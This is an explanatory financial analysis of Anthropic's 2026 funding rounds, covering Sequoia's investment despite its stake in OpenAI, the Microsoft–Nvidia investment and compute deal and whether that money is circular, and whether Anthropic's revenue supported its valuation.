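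Roelof Botha stopped leading Sequoia in November 2025, and partners Alfred Lin and Pat Grady took over. Garfinkle (2025), in *Roelof Botha steps aside as Sequoia’s steward*, described him as stepping aside, while The Decoder wrote that he was ousted. News of the Anthropic investment came less than three months after the change. McEvoy, Weinberg and Liu, in *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*, describe the firm as racing to win AI deals under Lin and Grady.

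Sequoia's change of leadership helps explain why it bought Anthropic shares, but not why it was willing to own competitors, since it had already invested in both OpenAI and xAI under Botha. He reportedly objected to concentrating money in a few expensive companies, which is a separate concern from conflicts of interest.

Sequoia also invested very late. Anjney Midha, an Anthropic investor, said more than 20 venture firms turned the company down in its early days, according to *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In 2023, investors could still buy in at a valuation of about $5 billion. Sequoia invested at a valuation of $350 billion, about 70 times as much.

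### How much did Sequoia invest?

Neither Sequoia nor Anthropic announced how much Sequoia invested. In August 2026 the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, in *红杉资本据悉完成一轮100亿美元募资，决定向Anthropic追加投资25亿美元*, relayed a report that Sequoia's partners had discussed putting another $1 billion into Anthropic in May and settled on $2.5 billion. By October the firm had invested a total of $3 billion for a stake of about 1%, according to people cited by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *造富盛宴临近兑现* (2026).

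Subtracting one figure from the other leaves about $500 million for the Series G. That would be under 2% of the round and a third of the $1.5 billion that The Decoder reported for each of the two lead investors, GIC and Coatue.

These figures don't fit together well. At each round's full share price, $500 million in February and $2.5 billion in May would have bought about 6.2 million shares, or roughly 0.4% of the company at its May valuation. Even if Sequoia had invested all $3 billion in February, it would have bought only about 0.7%. Either the 1% was rounded up generously, or Sequoia invested much more than $500 million in February, or both.

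### The old rule and its reasons

The rule against backing competitors made sense when venture firms owned large stakes in the companies they backed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when it went public in 2012, and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber in 2019. Each firm had a partner on the company's board.

A director sees the company's plans, finances and problems, and has a legal duty to act in its interests. Someone who sat on the boards of two rivals could hardly act in the interests of both. Even a partner who sat on only one board would have colleagues with money in the other company.

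Investors without a board seat can also learn a lot about a company. PoweredByAI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article, points out that private companies typically give their direct investors unpublished business information. Some of it, such as sales by customer or the timing of a new product, would be valuable to a competitor.

Investing in rivals can also make a venture firm's help less dependable. Firms advertise their contacts and advice as reasons for a founder to take their money instead of someone else's. Suppose two AI companies want to hire the same researcher, and a partner at a venture firm knows her well. If the firm owns shares in only one of the companies, the partner should clearly recommend that one, but if it owns shares in both, neither can count on the introduction.

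### Finix: the investment Sequoia gave up

Finix, a San Francisco payments software company, announced on 4 February 2020 that Sequoia had led its $35 million Series B. Shortly afterwards, Sequoia told Finix that the deal conflicted with Sequoia's earlier investment in Stripe, a much larger payments company.

Sequoia offered to return its shares, board seat and information rights and let Finix keep the money, according to Finix. Axios' *Behind Sequoia's stumble* (2020) described the $21 million as effectively a donation. Finix used part of the returned equity to raise another $10 million.

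Pat Grady, the partner who had led the investment, would be running Sequoia with Lin when it invested in Anthropic. He said in Finix's statement that the firm had at first concluded that Finix did not compete directly with any company it backed. After investing, it came across "a variety of small data points" that changed its view of the market. He attributed the decision to "Sequoia's desire to honor our commitments".

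The conflict at Finix was milder than the one at Anthropic in one respect, because Sequoia had thought that Finix and Stripe were in different businesses. Nobody could have thought that about Anthropic and OpenAI. But Sequoia was much more involved in Finix, where it had supplied 60% of the round and was due to take a board seat. In the Series G it was one of dozens of investors and probably supplied a few percent of the money at most. 金融界 reports that Spark Capital is the only venture firm known to have a seat on Anthropic's board.

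Sequoia has therefore changed its practice, but by less than a direct comparison with Finix suggests. The firm had given up its information rights in Finix as well as its board seat, which implies that it saw both as part of the problem.

### What Altman asked of OpenAI's investors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to stop the company's investors from backing its competitors. He had previously run Y Combinator, which invests in very young startups, so he was very familiar with the convention that venture investors don't back rival companies.

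Altman wrote in a private message that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to invest in competitors, and that "only a select few companies ever get to do that". The message was part of a discussion about an OpenAI board member who had co-founded Inflection, another AI company. It later became an exhibit in the court case between Musk and OpenAI, and TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) reproduces it.

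When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024, it asked investors in that round to stop backing Anthropic, xAI, the AI search company Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence, a lab started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The Information reported this, citing two people with direct knowledge. One of them said that the request was not part of any contract and that investors who ignored it would face no penalty.

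Altman denied telling investors that they would be barred from future rounds if they backed a company on the list. But he acknowledged saying that those who "made non-passive investments" in rivals would stop receiving OpenAI's confidential business information. Business Insider reported this from documents in the Musk case, and PoweredByAI repeated it on 24 February 2026.

Losing access to information hurts an investor that must decide whether to buy more shares, but much less than being shut out of the next round. The restriction also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A passive investment usually gives the owner no part in running the company. Under that definition, a small stake with no board seat would have been acceptable, and Sequoia could have joined the Series G and still received information from OpenAI. It is not publicly known whether Sequoia kept that access.

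### The case for owning several AI companies

The simplest argument for backing rivals is that nobody knows which company will win. Tom Nicholas, a historian of venture capital at Harvard Business School, told WIRED that few sophisticated investors seem convinced that one company will take the whole market, and that those who do expect a single winner don't know which it will be (*OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren't Picking Sides*, 2026).

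A hypothetical fund has $1 billion to invest in two companies. One will rise fivefold and the other will lose half its value, but the fund cannot tell which. If it puts everything into one company, it ends up with either $5 billion or $500 million, an average of $2.75 billion. If it divides the money equally, it gets $2.75 billion whichever company wins, so it earns the same average return without the risk of putting everything into the loser.

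That protection is limited because the two companies share many risks. If demand for AI disappoints or computing costs stay too high, both could lose half their value, and the fund would have $500 million left however it had divided the money. WIRED suggests that investors with stakes in both companies may be doubling their odds of success, but the shared risks make the gain smaller than that.

Venture firms mostly didn't make the same calculation about earlier pairs of rivals, partly because a firm that could buy 10% of a young company and help run it had some influence over whether it beat its rivals. A firm that buys well under 1% of a company worth $380 billion has almost no influence, so it gives up little by dividing its money, and Anthropic loses little if the firm's partners are not fully devoted to it.

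The amounts AI companies raise have also made it harder for them to insist that investors stay out of rivals. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion and OpenAI more than $180 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Before going public, Uber had raised about $20 billion and Facebook $2.4 billion. A company that needs this much money would soon run out of large investors if it accepted only those with no stake in a competitor.

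Investors also fear missing out. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group said that few large funds want to admit they missed both OpenAI and Anthropic. This explains less in Sequoia's case because it had already invested in OpenAI, but OpenAI's success would have made it easier to imagine what a stake in Anthropic might be worth.

### Does it matter if there is no board seat?

One investor told PoweredByAI that nobody sees the harm in backing rivals any more, as long as the firm has no board seat. Staying off the board mostly avoids conflicting legal duties, because an ordinary minority shareholder doesn't owe a company the loyalty a director does.

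Staying off a company's board doesn't prevent an investor from receiving its confidential information. Altman's threat to cut investors off from that information would have made no sense otherwise. Large banks and asset managers try to solve the problem by keeping information within separate teams. That is harder at a venture firm, where a small group of partners makes the biggest decisions together, as Sequoia's partners reportedly did when they decided on their second investment in Anthropic.

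An older solution is to ask the companies for permission. In 2023 Sound Ventures, the investment firm of the Hollywood talent manager Guy Oseary, already held shares in OpenAI and wanted to invest in Anthropic. It first got permission from both Altman and Dario Amodei, according to a person cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The conflict remains after both agree, but each company knows about it and can decide what to share with the investor.

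Sequoia's investment probably posed little risk to Anthropic, which is sophisticated enough to control what its shareholders see and needed money more than advice. The loss of the old rule matters more to a small startup whose main investor also backs a competitor, because the startup may depend on that investor for introductions and has less power to refuse a request for information.

### How many other Series G investors also owned OpenAI?

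PoweredByAI reports that at least a dozen of the 39 investors named in the Series G also had direct investments in OpenAI. Its list includes the startup investors Founders Fund, ICONIQ, Insight Partners and Sequoia, along with D1, Fidelity, TPG, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Philadelphia Inquirer adds Coatue and Altimeter. Altimeter had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, according to Bloomberg.

At least three of the seven firms that led or co-led the Series G (Coatue, Founders Fund and ICONIQ) also had money in Anthropic's closest rival. This is normal for hedge funds and mutual fund managers, which often own shares in competing public companies such as Coca-Cola and Pepsi.

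BlackRock funds invested in the Series G while Adebayo Ogunlesi, a senior managing director and board member at BlackRock, was a director of OpenAI. BlackRock runs many funds, and Ogunlesi may have had nothing to do with the purchase. Still, the usual defence that the investor has no board seat is weaker in BlackRock's case.

Some venture firms appeared to have backed only one of Anthropic and OpenAI. PoweredByAI found that Menlo Ventures, Bessemer, General Catalyst and Greenoaks had invested in Anthropic but apparently not OpenAI, while Andreessen Horowitz had done the reverse. It said its search was not exhaustive.

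The overlap is similar across all rounds. In June 2026, WIRED counted about 90 investors in both Anthropic and OpenAI, using data from PitchBook, which tracks private investments. They made up roughly a third of Anthropic's investors and 42% of OpenAI's. In September, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 95. PitchBook's list includes some investors who bought from existing shareholders and may never have dealt with either company, but it omits some investments, including Amazon's stake in OpenAI. These counts don't cover xAI, so they leave out anyone who invested only in xAI and Anthropic.

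### From one investor among many to lead

In May 2026 Sequoia led Anthropic's Series H with Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. GIC and Coatue, which had led the February round, were among six co-leads.

Sequoia's new role as a lead investor makes it harder to describe the firm as a passive owner, because it would have had reason to study Anthropic in detail while it still held shares in OpenAI. It had also reportedly committed two and a half times the sum its partners first discussed.

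## What was Microsoft's and Nvidia's part, and was their money circular?

Microsoft and Nvidia probably supplied about a quarter of the Series G, under an agreement made with Anthropic three months earlier. Microsoft rents Anthropic computing capacity that runs on Nvidia's chips, so some of the money the two companies invested was likely to return to them as sales. Critics call such deals circular. That description is accurate, but the sums were small compared with either company's revenue, and Anthropic had many other investors and customers.

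### The agreement of November 2025

The three companies announced the agreement on 18 November 2025. Anthropic (2025) gave these main terms:

- Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.
- Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, running on Nvidia chips.
- Anthropic would also contract for up to one gigawatt of additional capacity. Gigawatts measure the electricity a data centre can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.
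- Microsoft would offer Claude to its cloud customers and keep it available in its Copilot assistants.
- Nvidia and Anthropic would work together to make Claude run better on Nvidia's chips and to design future chips with Claude in mind.

Anthropic took on the firmer obligation. It committed to spend $30 billion, while Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest "up to" $15 billion between them. The announcement did not say how many years Anthropic had to spend the $30 billion, or what would decide whether the investors paid the full $15 billion.

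Microsoft gained a large new cloud customer and a second supplier of leading AI models. It already owned about 27% of OpenAI, and Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) describes Microsoft as moving from relying on OpenAI to using a mix of its own and other companies' models. Nvidia gained a bigger role at Anthropic, which also used chips from Amazon and Google. Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider.

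### How much had they paid by February?

The $30 billion included only "a portion" of Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments, and Anthropic did not say how much. The two companies' accounts give a reasonable estimate for Microsoft and a range for Nvidia.

Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in the quarter to June 2026, according to Axios. In that quarter, the Series H raised the price of Anthropic's preferred stock from $259.14 to $589.01, an increase of 127%. If Microsoft had bought at the Series G price and revalued its shares at the Series H price, its stake would have cost about $2.5 billion:

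$2.5 billion × 1.27 = $3.2 billion

A stake that cost $5 billion would have gained about $6.4 billion. Microsoft therefore probably invested half of its maximum in the Series G. On its balance sheet, private-company stakes carried at adjusted cost rose from $2.9 billion in June 2025 to $9.3 billion in March 2026, an increase large enough to include either half or all of the maximum (Microsoft, 2026).

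Nvidia's payment is harder to estimate. The agreement set a maximum of $10 billion. On Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 25 February, chief executive Jensen Huang spoke of "a $10 billion investment" in Anthropic, but he was describing what Nvidia had announced.

Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows that the company spent $12.8 billion on shares in private companies in the quarter to 25 January, up from $0.5 billion a year earlier. It put another $18.6 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in the next quarter, according to its quarterly report to 26 April 2026. Either total could include the whole $10 billion. The later quarter is more likely because the first Series G entry in Forge's data is dated 26 January, the day after Nvidia's financial year ended, though Nvidia could have paid in advance.

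Nvidia's later gains suggest that it had not paid the full $10 billion. Nvidia (2026) reported total unrealised gains of $9.1 billion on the private shares it held on 26 July, two months after the Series H. A $10 billion stake bought at the Series G price would alone have gained $12.7 billion. If Nvidia revalued its Anthropic shares in full, it spent at most about $7.1 billion on them at that price.

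The table shows what this means for the $30 billion, using the $2.5 billion estimate for Microsoft throughout.

| Nvidia's payment | Microsoft and Nvidia together | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to zero | $2.5 billion | $27.5 billion |
| $5 billion, half its maximum | $7.5 billion | $22.5 billion |
| $7.1 billion, the most its reported gains allow | $9.6 billion | $20.4 billion |

The middle row is the best guess because it assumes that Nvidia paid the same proportion as Microsoft. It also fits reports from late January and early February, which put the money from other investors at about $20 billion or slightly more, but no published figure confirms it. The last column probably also includes about $0.8 billion of converted loans, so the amount of new money was slightly lower than shown.

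### Following a dollar around the circle

Suppose Nvidia invests $1 in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends all of it on Azure. Suppose also, to keep the sums simple, that Microsoft spends 50 cents of that dollar on Nvidia chips and the rest goes to buildings, electricity, staff, other equipment and profit.

| Step | Who pays whom | Amount | How the recipient records it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nvidia pays Anthropic | $1.00 | New investment, not revenue |
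| 2 | Anthropic pays Microsoft | $1.00 | Revenue |
| 3 | Microsoft pays Nvidia | $0.50 | Revenue |

Microsoft and Nvidia have now recorded $1.50 of revenue between them, although nobody outside the circle has paid anything. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it reports a gross profit of 37.5 cents on chips that sell for 50 cents and cost 12.5 cents to make.

In cash, however, Nvidia is 62.5 cents worse off. It paid $1 for the shares and 12.5 cents to make the chips, and got 50 cents back. Profit and cash differ because accounting rules treat the shares as an asset, so buying them does not reduce profit.

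Nvidia's gain or loss depends on what happens to its Anthropic shares. If they keep their value, it owns $1 of stock that effectively cost it 62.5 cents. If they become worthless, it must write off the full $1, which more than cancels out the 37.5 cents of profit it reported earlier.

Real payments are much harder to follow. Nobody can match a particular dollar to the chip it paid for, because Microsoft usually has to buy chips before it can rent them out, and Anthropic keeps money from investors and customers together.

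If Nvidia had invested $5 billion by February and half of it came back as chip sales, those sales would have been $2.5 billion, or about 1.2% of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue for the year to January 2026. They would probably have been spread over several years. Even if all $10 billion came back, it would equal only about ten days of sales at the rate Nvidia reached by the summer.

### When would such a deal be misleading?

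A supplier's investment misleads people when it creates sales that wouldn't otherwise exist. If Anthropic had no customers, Nvidia would have to invest another dollar each time to repeat the sale in the example. Nvidia's reported revenue would look like demand for chips, but it would be Nvidia's own money and would stop when Nvidia stopped investing.

Now suppose a bank and a hospital pay Anthropic $1.50 to use Claude, and serving them costs Anthropic $1 in Azure capacity. Anthropic can pay its next Azure bill from that revenue, without more money from Nvidia. Nvidia's first dollar was then an ordinary investment that let Anthropic build up its service before all the revenue arrived.

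A supplier could also mislead its shareholders by overpaying for a customer's stock. If Nvidia paid $1 for Anthropic shares worth 80 cents, the extra 20 cents would in effect be a discount on chips, but Nvidia would report the full price of the chips as revenue and the overpayment as an investment.

The Anthropic deal does reasonably well on these tests. Microsoft and Nvidia promised at most $15 billion, half of what Anthropic agreed to spend on Azure, so at least $15 billion had to come from elsewhere. By February, they had paid an amount best estimated at a quarter of the Azure commitment.

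Anthropic also had substantial revenue from customers, so it was not spending only its suppliers' money. Its run-rate revenue more than tripled in the three months after the Series G, passing $47 billion in May, according to Anthropic (2026). It also has to pay for staff and for computing from other suppliers.

Most of these customers were probably independent, though some of the revenue passes through the same cloud companies. Lichtenberg reports that cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the businesses using Claude still provide that money. Microsoft also pays Anthropic to use Claude in Copilot, which creates a second, smaller circular flow of money.

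The share price is harder to judge. Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to the $350 billion valuation in November, before GIC and Coatue led the Series G at the same price. They therefore helped set the valuation, and they had a reason to be generous because they hoped to sell more to Anthropic. But investors with no chips or cloud capacity to sell put in more than $20 billion at that price, which suggests that Microsoft and Nvidia had not overpaid.

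The companies also disclosed the circular arrangement, so shareholders have enough information to object to it. They announced the investments and the Azure purchase together, and Nvidia says in its quarterly report that some of the AI developers it has invested in "may indirectly purchase or use our products in the cloud".

The investment may have affected where Anthropic bought its computing more than how much it bought. Anthropic needed large amounts of compute in any case, and Amazon and Google were willing to provide it using their own chips. Nvidia's money gave Anthropic a reason to use Nvidia's chips for part of that work. In that case, Nvidia's sales would be real, but the arrangement could still be unfair to a rival chipmaker that cannot afford to invest billions in its customers.

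### Critics and defenders

Two weeks after the Series G, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reported that Nvidia had drawn criticism for circular deals with customers such as OpenAI and CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips.

The headline figure overstates the case because it includes $40.6 billion that Nvidia spent on marketable securities, a category that covers government and corporate bonds as well as listed shares. At the end of that financial year, Nvidia held $39.1 billion of bonds and similar debt and $17.7 billion of listed shares. A better measure is the $17.5 billion it spent on private companies, which was still almost 12 times the previous year's total.

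On Nvidia's February call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya raised a related concern. Cloud companies were expected to spend close to $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, and he said many investors doubted this spending could keep growing, because it was squeezing the companies' cash flow. Part of that spending goes to Nvidia (Fortune, 2026). If cloud companies cut back, Nvidia would lose far more sales than it could replace by investing in AI developers.

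Huang replied that "compute equals revenues". AI developers sell tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and they cannot produce tokens without computing capacity. He cited the growing use of coding tools such as Claude Code as evidence of customer demand. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said on the same call that tokens were profitable and that the company followed a "disciplined process" for its investments.

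Huang's argument is only half right. Anthropic needs compute to earn revenue, but compute brings in revenue only if someone pays to use it. Customers were paying, and Anthropic's growth between February and May supports him, but that growth does not settle whether they will pay enough over the next decade. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments by November at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

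In Nvidia's August results announcement, Huang said that several AI labs were now growing at once, whereas a year earlier one lab had driven most of the construction. This broader demand reduces the danger that one lab's failure would bring down Nvidia's sales. But Nvidia has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the labs are not fully independent sources of demand, and a loss of confidence in AI could hurt all of them together.

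The criticism is more persuasive when applied to some of Nvidia's other arrangements. Nvidia reported these in the summer of 2026:

- It had bought $42.4 billion of shares in other companies in six months and committed to invest another $25 billion.
- It had agreed to pay up to $36 billion for capacity at cloud companies that buy its equipment. The amount falls as other customers use the capacity.
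- It had guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments on a data centre site for OpenAI. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

Nvidia pays more under the cloud agreements when outside demand is weak, so its payments could hide a shortage of customers for some time. The OpenAI guarantee makes Nvidia liable if a customer cannot pay. Nvidia's investment in Anthropic was simpler and safer, because it could lose no more than it paid for the shares.

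Lina Khan's objection about conflicts of interest applies to Microsoft as well as to Amazon and Google. It would still apply if all the revenue came from independent customers, and neither Huang's defence nor Anthropic's growth refutes it.

### What they did next

Microsoft and Nvidia had probably not finished investing when the Series G closed. The Series H in May included $15 billion that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, had promised earlier. Anthropic said that $5 billion of it came from Amazon and did not say who provided the rest. Google had made an initial payment of $10 billion under its April agreement, which would account for the other $10 billion. If so, the Series H included none of the money Microsoft had yet to invest.

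Microsoft and Nvidia bought more stock when Anthropic went public in November. They were among seven companies that bought a total of $26.0 billion of non-voting Class N shares alongside the IPO, at the public price of $83 a share. The other five were Google and the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, with TSMC buying through its investment arm.

Anthropic did not say in its closing announcement how much each company bought. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. That leaves about $12.5 billion for Nvidia, Microsoft, Micron and TSMC together.

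Some of that money may have completed the November 2025 agreement. If Microsoft and Nvidia had each paid half by February, together they had $7.5 billion left to invest, which would fit within the $12.5 billion. Google's and AMD's purchases in the sale reduced what they had still promised to invest. If Microsoft's and Nvidia's purchases did the same, waiting was expensive, because the two companies paid more than three times the Series G price after adjusting for the stock split.

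The seven companies supplied about 22% of the $119.5 billion raised in the IPO and private sale combined, close to Microsoft and Nvidia's estimated share in February. According to Zinner, five of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

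## Did Anthropic's revenue support a $380 billion valuation?

Anthropic's past sales were far too low to support a $380 billion valuation. Its recognised revenue (the revenue recorded in its accounts) was about $4.6 billion in 2025, so the Series G valued the company at about 83 times the previous year's sales. Investors were paying for growth, and revenue grew faster than the February figures implied. It reached $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). It was much harder to judge in February how much of each dollar of revenue Anthropic could keep after paying for compute, and that is still uncertain.

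### The figures Anthropic gave

Anthropic supported the price with these numbers:

- Run-rate revenue was $14 billion and had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years.
- Claude Code, its programming agent, had a run rate above $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of 2026.
- More than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier.
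- Eight of the Fortune 10, the ten largest US companies by revenue, used Claude.

The growth claim is roughly right. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) lists run rates of $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion in December 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025. The run rate therefore grew ninefold in 2025, slightly short of the claim. Recognised revenue rose 12-fold that year, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (Business Standard, 2026), a Reuters story based on Anthropic's confidential IPO filing.

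The customer counts are less informative. The 500 large customers qualified on annualised spending, so a company that spent about $83,000 in one busy month might have counted. The Fortune 10 figure doesn't show how much each company spent, and a company would count as a customer even if only one small team used Claude.

### How high was the price?

Investors often compare fast-growing companies by dividing valuation by revenue, because many of them have no profits. Anthropic's Series G valuation of $380 billion was about 27 times its run-rate revenue of $14 billion, and the pre-money valuation of $350 billion was 25 times. GIC and Coatue had accepted the same pre-money valuation in January, when the run rate was about $9 billion and the multiple was 39.

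The table compares this with other private AI and data companies. The figures for the Series H and the other companies come from *Anthropic*, a PitchBook analyst's note (Rolfes, 2026).

| Company and valuation | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Series F | $183 billion | over $5 billion | under 37 |
| Anthropic, Series G | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
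| OpenAI, $122 billion round | $852 billion | $25 billion to $33 billion | 26 to 34 |
| Anthropic, Series H | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| Databricks, a data software company | $134 billion | $5.4 billion | 25 |
| xAI, as part of SpaceX | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | 78 |

Anthropic's revenue multiple in February was therefore at the low end of the range for OpenAI, and it had fallen since September even though the valuation had doubled. A faster-growing company would normally have a higher multiple, so the Series G looks cheap by this comparison.

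The comparison only shows that investors priced Anthropic in line with similar companies. Many investors owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if they were too optimistic about AI in general, both prices were too high.

### What customers were buying

Coding was the main reason for Anthropic's growth. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, called Claude Code "the biggest catalyst". The figures in the announcement broadly support this. Claude Code made up 18% of run-rate revenue in February. Its run rate had more than doubled since 1 January, so it had added at least $1.25 billion, or a quarter of the company's $5 billion increase over those six weeks.

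Coding brought in more revenue than Claude Code's sales alone, because other companies' programming tools also run on Claude. Anthropic counts those companies' payments separately, as sales of model access.

Anthropic charges developers by the token, so an agent can increase a customer's bill even if the number of users stays the same. A person asking a chatbot a question might use a few thousand tokens. An agent fixing a bug reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests, reads the results and tries again, and every step uses more tokens.

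Sacra's *Anthropic* lists late 2026 prices for the mid-range model Sonnet 5.5 of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. An agent that reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $12, before any discount for text it reads repeatedly. A developer who runs several agents every day can easily spend more than the $20 monthly price of an ordinary Claude subscription.

Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion of its 2025 revenue from customers who pay by usage and $789 million from subscriptions. Most of its revenue could therefore grow very quickly, but customers could also cut their spending quickly.

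Cloud companies made Claude easier to buy. A large business often needs months to approve a new supplier, but it can add Claude to an existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest, as Bloomberg explains in Business Standard's *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (2026). In February Anthropic described Claude as the only leading AI model available on all three clouds.

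Anthropic also pointed to more than thirty products and features released in January. The best known was Cowork, which applies the methods of Claude Code to office work such as sales, legal and financial tasks. These releases can explain little of the $14 billion run rate, since it had already reached $9 billion before they came out. Investors could reasonably treat them as evidence that agents would spread beyond programming, but that was still a forecast in February.

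### Was Anthropic the market leader?

Anthropic called itself "the market leader in enterprise AI and coding", and GIC's chief investment officer for private equity called it "the clear category leader in enterprise AI". GIC had just led the round, so its opinion is not independent.

Market share figures have a similar problem. Rolfes credits Claude Code with 54% of enterprise coding, a number he took from another source. Menlo Ventures had published the same figure in a December 2025 survey. Menlo was a large Anthropic shareholder, so it stood to gain if people believed Anthropic was ahead. The survey could still be right, but it is weak evidence for the valuation.

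Rolfes also uses the 54% figure in two ways, once as Claude Code's share and once as the share of coding work that Claude powers. The second measure is much broader, since it would include rival tools that run on Claude.

Anthropic also cited an estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of public commits (saved changes to a program) on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. That share had doubled in a month. The growth is impressive, but public code includes many hobby projects, and most companies keep their code private.

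Anthropic was probably earning about twice as much from businesses as OpenAI by the middle of 2026, even allowing for differences in how the two companies count revenue. Patience and Rolfes both put the enterprise share of Anthropic's revenue at about 80%, which would be roughly $38 billion of its $47 billion run rate in May. OpenAI's run rate was over $40 billion by August, according to *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). Rolfes estimates that consumers provide 50% to 60% of OpenAI's revenue, which would leave $16 billion to $20 billion from businesses.

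The same calculation for February is much less favourable to Anthropic. Its enterprise run rate would have been about $11 billion. If OpenAI was already at $25 billion, the bottom of Rolfes's range, it was earning $10 billion to $12.5 billion from businesses. Anthropic's claim to lead the whole enterprise market was therefore doubtful when it raised the money, though its lead in coding was more credible.

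Usage can also shift quickly between suppliers. In one week of August 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third. Sacra notes that OpenRouter warns that token counts don't directly measure users or spending. Claude can earn more from fewer tokens because its prices are higher.

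### Did the accounts confirm the run rate?

A run rate can mislead if it reflects an unusually good month. Anthropic's later accounts provide a check on this, because its revenue for the first quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, should roughly match the run rates it announced before, during and just after that quarter.

Run-rate revenue was $9 billion at the end of December, $14 billion on 12 February and $30 billion in early April. Assuming steady growth between those dates, the sum is:

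- From the end of December to 12 February, 43 days at an average annual pace of $11.5 billion gives about $1.35 billion.
- From then to the end of March, 47 days at an average annual pace of about $21 billion gives about $2.7 billion.

The total is about $4 billion. Lipschultz and Metz reported actual revenue of $4.73 billion, so the announced run rates had understated sales.

A delay in the figures could account for the difference. The announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic calculates its run rate. If each figure was based on the four weeks before it was published, it would have been about two weeks out of date. Because revenue was growing so quickly, moving the whole curve two weeks earlier raises the estimate to between $4.7 billion and $4.9 billion.

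Second-quarter revenue also beat expectations. Anthropic reported $11.6 billion, after telling investors to expect $10.9 billion, according to Patience. The table shows revenue by quarter. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the full-year total minus the first nine months, both from Sacra.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second quarter 2025 | $0.79 billion | |
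| Third quarter 2025 | $1.4 billion | about 78% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | $2.04 billion | about 46% |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

### Slower growth in the third quarter

Bloomberg first reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Anthropic's amended registration statement of 2 November gave $16.96 billion. According to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), revenue grew by $6.8 billion in the second quarter but by only $5.4 billion in the third, the first quarter in which it grew by fewer dollars than in the quarter before.

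Lower prices explain a little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Adding the $600 million back would raise growth from 47% to 52%, still far below the 144% of the second quarter. That may overstate the effect, because lower prices probably led some customers to use Claude more.

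The commentator Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had become less competitive. He cites users' dislike of several Opus models, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from users of its Fable model, and a strong new model from OpenAI. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. His suggestions can't be confirmed from the accounts.

The slowdown looks less alarming because revenue also grew by about 46% in a quarter at the end of 2025, and the faster growth in the first half of 2026 was the exception. At 47% a quarter, revenue still more than quadruples in a year, but that pace is much harder to sustain starting from $17 billion than from $2 billion. Sacra estimates that the run rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

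### Gross or net: counting sales through the clouds

When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a marketing cost. This is called gross booking. Under net booking, Anthropic would record only the price minus that fee as revenue.

Suppose a bank pays $1 for Claude through its Amazon account and Amazon keeps 16 cents.

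| | Gross booking | Net booking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $1.00 | $0.84 |
| Fee recorded as a cost | $0.16 | none |
| Left before other costs | $0.84 | $0.84 |

Both methods produce the same profit, but gross booking produces higher revenue, which makes a company look cheaper as a multiple of sales.

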